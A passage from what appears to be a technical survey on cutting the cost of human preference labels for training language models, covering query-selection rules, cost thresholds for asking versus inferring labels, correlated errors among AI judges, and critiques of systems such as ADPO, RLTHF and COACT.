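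But choosing pairs with a large gap isn't enough, since the rule that Oh and colleagues tested also did this. The difference may lie in which model predicts the gap. Their rule uses the policy's own implicit scores, so it tends to pick comparisons that the policy already gets right, and labels that confirm a confident prediction barely change the policy. DRTS and DeltaUCB predict the gap with a separate ensemble, so the policy may not have learned it yet. Lin and colleagues give a similar explanation for APLP's poor results in later rounds. Early on, APLP finds pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, but once the predictions improve, it mostly finds pairs that the model has already learned.

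Some reported savings also include the effects of other changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained on 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels. The baseline collected all its answers from the starting policy, while the new method updated its policy after every 64 prompts, so later comparisons involved better answers. The new method also used a small change to the training formula that prevented the policy from getting worse late in training. The tenfold saving therefore doesn't measure the effect of query choice alone. A fair test would use the paper's own online version as the baseline, since it has both advantages but picks two of 16 answers at random. The paper's prediction of a thousandfold saving with a million labels extrapolates well beyond the experiments.

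### Large gaps and labels nobody has to give

DeltaQwen, in the last row of the ActiveUltraFeedback table, paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a model about 50 times smaller, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better instead of using a judge. The resulting policy improved more than any other in the table.

DRTS and DeltaUCB need far fewer labels than random choice, but many of the labels they request may be easy to infer. With a score gap of 3, for example, a person's label would match the prediction 19 times out of 20. A developer could train on inferred labels for such pairs and pay people to judge others. This applies less to DeltaUCB, which also picks pairs whose gap is uncertain but could be large, and a person's answer is more useful for those.

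But model size is a crude guide to preference. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was far worse than the one trained on random pairs, and the policy's advantage shrank sharply when either of two alternatives replaced DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the pairs always come from the same two models. Query choice therefore still had a clear advantage over labels inferred from model size, but mainly outside the setting where it seemed to save the most.

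### What simulated answers can't show

A reward model or AI judge is usually more consistent than a group of people. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback scores each answer separately, so its preferences can't be circular. Asghari and colleagues add randomness by drawing each preference from the Bradley–Terry formula, but their reward model assumes the same kind of noise. Neither method simulates tired annotators or two groups with opposite preferences.

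Simulations also ignore that people tend to take longer over close pairs. Rules that favour such pairs may therefore save less human effort than label counts suggest, while rules that favour large gaps may save more. People may also have to wait while the developer retrains the model between rounds, whereas they can answer random questions without a break.

Another problem is that the same model supplies the labels and grades the results. If a reward model favours long answers, for example, a query rule may help the policy learn this bias faster, and the test will count it as progress. Lin and colleagues chose their labeller because the policy wrote new answers in every round, and nobody had labelled them.

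Results are less encouraging on stored human labels. These contain real disagreement, but a rule can only choose from pairs that people have already labelled, and it can't get another person's label for the same pair. When Zhou and Biyik used stored crowd labels for their robot tasks, none of their five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. On human choices from Chatbot Arena, the entropy rule did worse than random choice.

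None of these studies measured the saving in human effort. That would require timing people as they answered both chosen and random questions, then comparing the models trained on their answers. Bıyık and colleagues did ask people questions live, but they compared two query rules and had no random baseline.

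## When a human answer is worth its price

Even if a query rule saves thousands of labels, the remaining ones may not be worth buying. That depends on the price of an answer and the harm a wrong label would do. For a single pair, we can combine both in one formula.

### A threshold for one pair

Suppose a model predicts with confidence p that people prefer item A, and its confidence is accurate. A wrong label would cost the developer L. If the developer fills in the prediction, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If they instead pay a person c for an answer that is wrong with probability η, the expected cost is c + ηL. Asking is cheaper when c + ηL is less than (1 − p)L, which means

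p < 1 − η − c/L

With c = 1, L = 5 and η = 0.1, the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. At 60% confidence, inferring the label costs 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average and asking costs 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so the developer should ask. At 80% confidence, inferring costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average and asking costs 1.5, so the developer should infer the label.

The threshold is never higher than 1 − η, even if answers are free. When a model with 95% confidence disagrees with a person who is right 90% of the time, the model is still more likely to be right, as long as their errors are independent. There is a price above which no answer is worth buying. A model's confidence in its preferred answer is at least 50%, so with L = 5 and η = 0.1 the developer should never pay more than 2 for an answer.

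The rule depends heavily on calibration. The table applies the rule to the 10,000 predictions from the earlier calibration example, with the same costs. In the last column, the model's real accuracy is halfway between 50% and its stated confidence.

| Policy | Total cost if calibrated | Total cost if overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Infer every label | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Ask about every pair | 15,000 | 15,000 |
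| Ask below 70% confidence | 12,125 | 15,813 |

The threshold saves 19% compared with asking people about every comparison or inferring every one, provided the model is calibrated. If the model is overconfident, using the threshold costs more than asking about everything, because the developer accepts 4,500 inferred labels and a third of them are wrong.

### Where the rule comes from

The threshold is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. Chow's classifier may refuse to classify a case for a fixed fee, and it should refuse whenever the expected loss from a mistake is higher than the fee. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with a fee of 0.2 and a loss of 1 for a mistake, where the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. In our example, the fee is the full cost of asking a person,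 1.5, which is 0.3 of the loss from a mistake, so the cutoff is 70%.

Research on learning to defer, in which a model decides when to pass a case to an expert, weighs accuracy against cost in the same way. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests charging a weighted penalty for the expert's errors plus a fixed fee, which corresponds to ηL + c. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that the best policy passes a case on when the gain in accuracy exceeds the cost. They study a cheap model and an expensive one, but replacing the expensive model with a person gives our threshold.

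Decision theorists reach the same result through the value of information, which is the most someone should pay to learn a fact before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work on the idea from 1959 onwards. An answer reduces the expected loss from (1 − p)L to ηL. At 60% confidence, the answer is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than a price of 1.

### Putting a price on a wrong label

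The hardest number to estimate is L, the harm from a wrong label. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the penalty for refusing is difficult to set when it is measured in different units from the harm of a mistake. A human label has a price in dollars, but a wrong label makes a policy slightly worse. The harm also varies between pairs. Choosing the worse of two soup recipes matters less than choosing the wrong dose of a medicine.

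Instead of setting L directly, a developer can fix the number of human labels or the acceptable error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all these versions lead to the same kind of strategy, with a cutoff on expected error. So a developer who can afford 5,500 human labels can ask people about the 5,500 predictions with the lowest confidence, provided people are equally reliable on every pair.

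The cutoff still implies a value for L, the cost of a wrong label, which is c / (1 − η − cutoff). If labels cost $1 each (c) and 10% of them are wrong (η), a cutoff of 70% implies that a wrong label costs $5, and a cutoff of 85% implies $20. A developer who uses the 85% cutoff but thinks $20 is too high is buying too many labels.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, start from a target error rate. Their method sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a person, and uses a sample of labelled items to set the two cutoffs between them. They report a 78.51% reduction in annotation cost on common benchmarks, with a statistical guarantee that the error rate stays within the target. The developer still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

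### When a low-confidence pair isn't worth asking about

So far, η has been the same for every pair, but for a pair that splits people evenly, like the goldfish poems, it is 0.5. The threshold then falls below 50% at any price, so the developer should never ask people about it. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that a cutoff based only on the first model's confidence fails in this situation, because it sends on cases that the second model can't judge any better.

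The same problem arises when the person lacks the expertise to judge. A crowd worker who guesses between the tax memos adds no information, so the answer isn't worth even a few cents. If the inferred label has a 50% chance of being right, a tax lawyer who charges $4 and is right 95% of the time is worth asking when a wrong label costs more than about $9.

The developer can also leave the pair out. Suppose this loses 2, the value of what the model would have learned from the label. With c = 1 and L = 5 again, the best choice is different for each of the three pairs in the query-rule example.

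| Pair | Model's confidence | Human error rate | Cost of inferring | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish poems | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 3.50 | **2.00** |
| Tax memos | 50% | 2% | 2.50 | **1.10** | 2.00 |
| An obvious pair | 95% | 5% | **0.25** | 1.25 | 2.00 |

A cost of 2 is probably too high for the poems because the model has little to learn from them, and a lower cost would strengthen the case for leaving them out. The model's confidence can't distinguish the poems from the memos, but disagreement within an ensemble can help, as can repeated human answers to a sample of similar pairs.

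In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) describe a quality-control system that can take five actions on a label: accept it, have another judge check it, get a new label, send the item for a final decision, or leave the label unresolved. The system plans several steps ahead because a cheap check may be worthwhile only if a more expensive one can follow. This reduced expected losses by an average of 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead.

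### Answers that improve later predictions

The threshold also counts only the benefit to the pair in question, but a human label changes the model's predictions for other pairs. If V is the value of those improvements, the rule becomes

p < 1 − η − (c − V)/L

Suppose an answer about the tax memos raises the model's accuracy on each of 200 similar pairs by a tenth of a percentage point. With L = 5, V is 200 × 0.001 × 5 = 1, which raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. V is usually largest when the model has seen few labels, so a developer should ask people more often at the start and lower the threshold as the model improves.

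Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, calculate this wider benefit directly. For each unlabelled item, they update the model once for each possible answer, estimate the cost of its errors on all items, and average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of asking is the reduction in expected cost minus the price of the label. They buy the most valuable label, update the model and repeat until no remaining label is worth its price.

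This stopping rule can end labeling too early, since several labels may be worth buying together even if none is worth buying alone. Kapoor and colleagues report good accuracy at significantly lower total cost in a test on classifying voice messages, although they used only about 20 labels. Their method requires L and c in the same currency and an estimate of how often people will use the finished model. A preference label for a widely used chatbot may therefore be worth far more than the same label for a small experiment.

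### An exchange rate for whole datasets

Developers usually have to choose between a few hundred human labels and thousands of inferred ones, so they also need to know how much an inferred label is worth in training. The answer is simple if the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions.

If a label counts as +1 when it favours A and −1 when it favours B, and people prefer A 55% of the time, correct labels average 0.1. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random halves that average to 0.05 but barely changes the random variation around it, so detecting the preference takes about four times as many labels. In general, an error rate of ε multiplies the average by 1 − 2ε, so each label is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one.

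| Error rate | Value of one label, near-tie | Labels needed to replace 100 clean ones | Value if 90% of people prefer one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 156 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 400 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 2,500 | 0.015 |

The last column uses the full Fisher information formula instead of the approximation. When nearly everyone agrees, clean labels vary little and random errors add most of the noise, so an inferred label is worth less than the simple rule implies. Disagreement between careful people doesn't count as error, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it.

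Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, apply the exchange rate to mixed datasets, for a system that combines human and self-generated labels. With N clean labels and M inferred ones, the effective number of labels is

N + M(1 − 2ε)²

Their theorem states that adding M inferred labels with error rate ε to N clean labels divides the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one by at least √(1 + M(1 − 2ε)²/N). For example, 300 clean labels and 1,200 inferred labels with 25% errors count as 600 clean labels, so the gap would shrink by at least 29%.

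But "at least" is too strong. The proof shows that an inferred label carries at most (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one, then treats this maximum as the exact value. It also compares upper limits on the two shortfalls, which doesn't determine the ratio between the shortfalls. The effective number of labels is therefore a best case, even when the errors are independent.

### A thousand-dollar budget

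*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) sets the price of a human judgment at 1 and that of an AI judge's score at 0.01 for an experiment on published human preferences. Suppose a developer has $1,000 and pays these prices in dollars. People answer one comparison in five at random, which makes 10% of their labels wrong, so each human label is worth 0.64 of a clean one.

| Purchase | Error rate of inferred labels | Effective clean labels |
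|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels | none bought | 640 |
| 800 human and 20,000 inferred labels | 10% | 13,312 |
| 800 human and 20,000 inferred labels | 25% | 5,512 |
| 800 human and 20,000 inferred labels | 40% | 1,312 |
| 800 human and 20,000 inferred labels | 46% | 640 |

By this calculation, replacing 200 human labels with inferred ones pays off even if the judge is right only 55% of the time. The formula even implies that the developer should buy no human labels, since 100,000 inferred labels with a 40% error rate would count as 4,000 clean ones. But without human labels, the developer couldn't know that the error rate was 40%.

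*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares human labels with labels from a language model at real prices, though the labels are for hate speech rather than preferences. The researchers paid $44 for 530 human labels on examples chosen by a query rule, and $29 for about 25,000 labels from the model. They trained four text classifiers on each set. Three scored higher with the model's labels, by 0.048 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fourth scored about the same with either set.

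The exchange rate predicts this outcome, but it would have done so for almost any language model, because with 47 times as many labels, the model by the formula needs to be right only about 57% of the time.

### Testing the formula on the probe

The probe trained on 500 human answers is a harder test. Its labels matched human ones about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF, so each should be worth 0.04 of a human label, and 50,000 of them worth 2,000. In practice, policies trained with DPO on the probe's labels performed about as well as those trained on 1,000 human labels, and clearly worse than those trained on 2,500.

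The estimate therefore seems too high, perhaps by a factor of two. The larger problem is that the formula has no upper limit. Five million probe labels would count as 200,000 human ones, even though they would all depend on the same 500 answers and the same pretraining.

The formula fails because one model's errors are not independent. If a probe favours longer answers, it will be wrong in much the same way wherever people prefer the shorter answer. Random errors in thousands of labels largely cancel out, but a shared bias stays the same size however many labels the probe produces.

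A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence remains when errors are correlated. If n labels have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and then stops increasing. For the probe, an average correlation of only 0.00002 would reduce 50,000 labels to the equivalent of 25,000 independent ones, or 1,000 human labels. Even an unlimited supply of probe labels could then never be worth more than 2,000. This is only a rough illustration, since the formula describes averages and a policy learns in a more complicated way.

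### Agreement between AI judges

Buying labels from several AI judges doesn't solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

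*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of preference labels, found somewhat less overlap, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

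Errors that AI judges share can also lead a developer to skip a human label that was worth buying. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and an AI judge approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If two such judges make independent errors and both approve the label, the probability that it is right rises to 97%. If there is also a 50% chance that the judges share a bias that makes them approve the label whether or not it is right, their approval raises the probability to only 79%. A developer who requires 90% would accept the label in the first case and ask a person in the second.

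More approvals from judges with the same possible bias would lower the probability, to 72% after ten, because so many approvals in a row are more likely to come from the bias than from independent judgment. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that a method that doesn't account for this possibility can assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong label. Their system tracks both explanations, and can buy a new label instead of another check when further checks can't distinguish between them.

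### Costs missing from the price of a label

Choosing questions takes computing time. Kapoor and colleagues' method updates the model twice for every candidate pair, so a pool of 20,000 pairs requires 40,000 updates before a person answers anything. They use a faster approximation instead. Xu, Parmar and colleagues generate eight answers to each prompt to see how consistent the model is. On their maths datasets, they do this for 1,675 prompts in each round and select 300 pairs for labelling, or about 45 generated answers per label. In Oh and colleagues' test, a cycle took about 20 times as long with query choice as with random pairs.

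Even the AI judge's prediction may not be worth buying. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats it as an optional purchase, followed by a human label only if the extra information justifies the cost. A developer who already expects to ask a person may waste money by paying for a prediction first.

Waiting between rounds also costs money. If ten lawyers at $125 an hour wait for one hour while the developer retrains the model, the delay costs $1,250, enough for about 300 of the comparisons in the legal study. Larger rounds reduce the waiting but make the later questions in each round less well chosen. A developer can also give people other work in the meantime, which is easier on a crowd platform than under a contract with specialists.

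Harder questions cost more to ask, and people get more of them wrong. Suppose a close pair takes twice as long to judge and people get it wrong 25% of the time instead of 10%. With L = 5, the threshold drops from 0.7 to 1 − 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.35, so the pair isn't worth asking about. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic let the system choose how much time to give a person for each label, trading quality against cost. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lets the price depend on which two language models wrote the answers.

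Auditing can cost more than any of these. The threshold requires calibrated confidence, the exchange rate requires a known error rate, and a developer needs human labels to check either. *Careful Judge* (2026) therefore counts every human answer a system uses, including those for training, validation and calibration. A developer needs roughly 290 randomly chosen human labels to measure an error rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, and about 800 to measure it to within three. At $1 per label, the more precise check would use most of the thousand-dollar budget.

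Choosing comparisons at random is often good enough for an audit. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, used human labels to correct a model's estimate of an average. On three real datasets and one artificial one, asking at random was about as precise as a mixed rule that partly favoured uncertain cases, and often slightly more precise. An error rate is also an average, so a developer can probably use random choice for the audit's share of the label budget.

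## Systems that ask about some pairs and infer the rest

Several systems build their training method around a confidence threshold that separates the pairs worth asking people about from those a model can label itself. They differ mainly in how they decide which predictions to trust. Most of their tests involved no live human answers, which affects how much weight their reported savings deserve.

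### Asking only when the prediction is uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, present two methods: APPO, which comes with proofs, and ADPO, a practical version for language models. APPO scores answers with a weighted sum of known features. For each prompt, it draws one answer at random and looks for the answer that could plausibly beat it by the most. It then works out how much the earlier human labels reveal about this pair. If x is the difference between the two answers' features, the remaining uncertainty is

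√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over all the pairs people have labelled, plus a small starting value. APPO asks a person only when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ. Otherwise it skips the question and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose two flats differ only by one unit of commuting time. After n questions about such pairs, the uncertainty is about 1/√n, so with a threshold Γ of 0.1, APPO stops asking after about 100 questions. With d features, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to d/Γ². The stopping rule doesn't depend on the predicted probability, so APPO would also stop asking about goldfish poems once people had judged enough similar pairs.

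Ji and colleagues prove limits on the number of questions and on regret, the total amount by which the chosen answers fall short of the best ones. Neither limit grows with the number of prompts, but both depend on Δ, the smallest gap in score between a best answer and a worse one. Halving Δ doubles the limit on regret and quadruples the limit on questions, while doubling the number of features quadruples both. An earlier algorithm's limit on questions also grew with the cube of the number of possible answers, which makes that limit useless for a chatbot.

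The limits on the number of questions are still far too high to be practical for language models. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the smallest gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, d²/Δ² is then about 6.7 billion questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting APPO's threshold also requires knowing Δ in advance. The paper suggests trying several values, but each trial could require more labels.

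ADPO uses DPO's implicit scores instead of fixed features. If the policy's scores for two answers differ by less than the threshold, ADPO asks a person for a label. Otherwise, it trains on the policy's own prediction. The default threshold of 1.5 corresponds to 82% confidence. (A formula in Ji and colleagues' 2024 version reverses the two cases, but the results fit this description.) This rule is much cruder than APPO's because it doesn't distinguish the tax memos from the goldfish poems. The proofs for APPO don't cover ADPO.

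In the 2024 version, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 pairs and averaged its scores on six standard tests.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
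| ADPO without inferred labels, threshold 1.0 | 40,000 | 58.44 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |

ADPO slightly outscored DPO with about half the labels. The lead came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where ADPO was 3.6 points ahead. On the other five tests, it was 0.3 points behind on average. When ADPO relied more on inferred labels, with only 16,000 requested ones, its TruthfulQA score rose by another 2.9 points, but its score on school maths problems fell to 20.4%, below the starting model's 27.9%. In the 2025 version, ADPO matched or beat DPO on two chatbot benchmarks with less than half the labels.

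The query rule contributed little by itself, so any advantage came from the inferred labels. When the researchers dropped the confident pairs instead of training on the policy's predictions for them, the policy scored slightly lower on average than DPO stopped early, despite using more labels.

Training on its own predictions also reduced the number of labels ADPO requested, from 40,000 to 16,000 at a threshold of 1.0. Self-training inflates confidence, so ADPO may have skipped some questions it should have asked.

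### Using a reward model to find labelling mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses GPT-4o to label every pair and then looks for the wrong labels. It trains a reward model on these labels and calculates a margin for each pair, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other one. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. A negative margin means that the reward model scores the other answer higher, even though it was trained on GPT-4o's label.

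The researchers rank the pairs by margin and plot them as a curve, which has two sharp bends. Above the upper bend, they trust GPT-4o's labels. Below the lower bend, many labels are likely to be wrong. If the upper bend is at a margin of 2, the system flips every label with a margin below −2 without asking anyone. This assumes that a margin below −2 is as strong a sign that a label is wrong as a margin above 2 is that a label is right. People label pairs from −2 upward, where the reward model's scores contradict GPT-4o's labels less strongly.

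The next reward model trains on the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated, typically four times, to keep the far more numerous AI labels from outweighing it. A second setting keeps some of the doubtful pairs between the two bends out of training. The cycle then repeats. The researchers found it most efficient to run these cycles on a random quarter of the data and have the final reward model label the rest.

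The automatic flips can replace correct labels with wrong ones. If GPT-4o usually favours longer answers, the reward model may learn that longer is better. A pair where GPT-4o correctly chose the shorter answer would then look like a mistake, and the system could flip its label.

Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The 6% and 7% are shares of each whole dataset. The system worked on only part of HH-RLHF, and people labelled about a quarter of the pairs in that part. For a dataset of 160,000 pairs, 6% is still 9,600 human labels.

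After the reward model had labelled the rest of HH-RLHF, a new one trained on the full set reached 91.8% accuracy. That is surprisingly high for this dataset, because under the formula derived earlier from annotator agreement, a predictor can reach 91.8% only if two annotators agree on at least 85% of pairs, and Bai and colleagues measured 63%. The test labels were probably much cleaner than ordinary crowd answers, so the same system might do considerably worse with a real crowd.

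Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers suggest that RLTHF beat the full set of human labels because its filtering removed noisy labels. On TL;DR, human labels are also easy to match, since they beat GPT-4o's by only one point.

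The RLTHF paper reports that human labels improved the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. But the random baseline only replaces some of GPT-4o's labels with human ones, while RLTHF also repeats the human labels and filters the others. Without repetition or filtering, five rounds of targeted questions raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 75.7% with filtering but no human labels, and 87.7% with the full method. The ratio of 15.9 therefore doesn't measure the benefit of choosing the right questions, which would require comparing RLTHF with random labels that had the same repetition and filtering.

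Asking in several rounds helped by up to 4.2 points compared with spending the same budget at once. Splitting the budget more finely made no clear difference, and the researchers recommend about two batches. As the first labeller, GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but with 10% human labels the gap almost disappeared on both.

### Checking confident answers too

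A system that asks people only about predictions below a confidence threshold never catches its confident mistakes. COACT, the system whose theorem gave the effective number of labels earlier, uses part of its labeling budget to have people check confident predictions.

For each question, Xu, Parmar and colleagues have the model write eight solutions and count how many reach the same final answer. Suppose five solutions to a maths problem end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The system labels a solution ending in 12 as preferred and the one ending in 9 as rejected. The pair's consistency is 5/8, the share of solutions that end in 12. Pairs with a consistency above a threshold keep their labels unless the system picks them for checking. A threshold of 4/8 or 5/8 worked best.

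The system sends two kinds of pairs to an oracle, a labeller whose answers it treats as correct. The first kind has the lowest consistency. The second has high consistency, but the question is unlike any that the oracle has confirmed the model can answer. The system measures this difference as the distance from the question to the nearest confirmed one, using the model's activations near its last layer. A large distance suggests that all the solutions may share a mistake.

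With Llama 3 8B in the final round, 83% to 87% of the confident labels selected by the distance rule were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the least consistent labels were selected from the same confident group. Random selection found far fewer errors. The system also uses confirmed questions as examples for writing new ones, which it labels by consistency.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after four rounds with 300 oracle labels each. WebInstruct is a set of physics problems, and the other two are maths tests.

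| Model and test | Start | Random choice | Best other query rule | COACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The paper's main reported gains, 8 to 13 points, are measured against the starting models. COACT beat the strongest competitor by 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the text reports 4 to 8. On MATH, Llama 3 was so weak at first that its own labels limited its improvement, and COACT came last in the first round.

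As with ADPO, most of the benefit came from the extra training data. With COACT's oracle labels alone, Llama 3 scored 36.4% on GSM8K, lower than with the best other query rule. Oracle labels alone also did worse than the best other rule on the other two tests. Adding self-labelled pairs raised the GSM8K score to 41.2%, and adding the new questions as well raised it to 43.6%.

All of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Consistency is a good guide to correctness on such tasks because solutions with different mistakes usually reach different answers. By the fourth round, the correlation between consistency and correctness was at least 0.95 on every test. Poems have no final answers to count, so the method can't label them without some other measure of agreement. Xu, Parmar and colleagues list the focus on objective answers as a limitation.

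### Giving AI labellers human examples

Human labels can also directly improve the inferred ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs, mostly with existing labels of uneven quality. They used a small human-labelled set to guide AI models in relabelling the pairs.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, the protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it against the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. They looked for fewer for pairs it got right with less than full confidence, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

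Several language models, rather than people, labelled these pairs. Each model's prompt included, as examples, similar pairs that people had already labelled. The system took each model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts and combined the models' answers. After eight rounds, the second stage used no human labelling. The system kept a pair's existing label if the reward model was confident about it, and put the other pairs through further automatic checks.

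The researchers trained the final reward models on 26 million of the 40 million pairs. The version built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. On a benchmark of real people's preferences, it scored 70.6, compared with 64.2 for the earlier model and 67.7 for GPT-4o. The models differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how many human labels the method saved.

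### Choosing the better judge for each pair

A system can also send doubtful pairs to a stronger model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this during reinforcement learning in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, and reward models judge unfamiliar answers poorly. Language models that reason before judging judge these better but cost much more to run. The system therefore uses the fast reward model by default and calls the stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain. At the 15 cents per comparison estimated earlier for GPT-5.2 Pro, judging a million pairs would cost $150,000, compared with $15,000 for a tenth of them.

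Asking the stronger judge has the same form as asking a person, with a lower price c and a different error rate η. The judge can fix mistakes that come from the reward model's limited training, but it can't reveal a preference that no available model has learned, such as one customer's dislike of bullet points.

Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a person or a language model would judge a pair better, so in *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a router, HyPER, that learns from data which pairs benefit from human labels. They collected MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs labeled by both people and language models, and used it to train a model that predicts how well a reward model would do if it learned from a given mixture of human and AI labels. The router then looks for the mixture with the best predicted result.

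Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. When the reward models picked the best of several answers, the gain was 2% to 3%. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, possibly because AI models already handle the simplest prompts well and people also struggle with the most complex ones.

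HyPER needs thousands of pairs labelled by both people and models before it can save any human labelling. But Miranda and colleagues report that it also works on preference datasets it wasn't trained on, so a developer might be able to reuse the router without paying for those labels again.

### Who gave the human labels

These systems all aim to make better use of human judgment, but the tests used very different substitutes for it.

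| System | Source of the "human" labels | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO | stored labels from GPT-4 | DPO with all labels | similar scores with about half the labels |
| RLTHF | labels stored with the datasets | all human labels | similar or better quality with 6–7% of them |
| COACT | GPT-5 with an answer key | other query rules, same budget | 0.3 to 4.8 points more accurate |
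| Skywork-Reward-V2 | live annotators with AI assistance | other reward models | higher average on seven benchmarks |
| HyPER | people who labelled MultiPref | only human or only AI labels | 7–13% better on RewardBench |

Ji and colleagues describe ADPO's labels as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so their result shows that a policy can learn GPT-4's preferences from fewer labels. COACT's oracle was given the correct solutions, and a simple program could have used those to label most pairs for free. GPT-5 did about as well without them, which the researchers take as a sign that a strong model can replace people. On maths problems, that only requires the model to get the right answer.

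ADPO and RLTHF are the only two of these systems whose main claim is that they need fewer labels, and both measure the saving against a full dataset. This makes the saving look large, because the last labels in a big dataset often add very little. For example, DPO had made about 96% of its improvement after 35,700 of the 62,000 labels, and ADPO matched that score with 24,000. At equal quality, ADPO therefore saved at most about a third of the labels, and less if DPO had reached that score earlier.

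The counts also leave out the labels needed to choose the settings. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues chose a quarter of the data after comparing several sizes on labelled test pairs. ADPO's threshold of 1.5 gave the best benchmark average of the four values tried, and COACT's consistency threshold needs tuning for each dataset. A developer with no labels would have to pay for a labelled test set or rely on settings that worked on someone else's data.

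## How inferred labels go wrong

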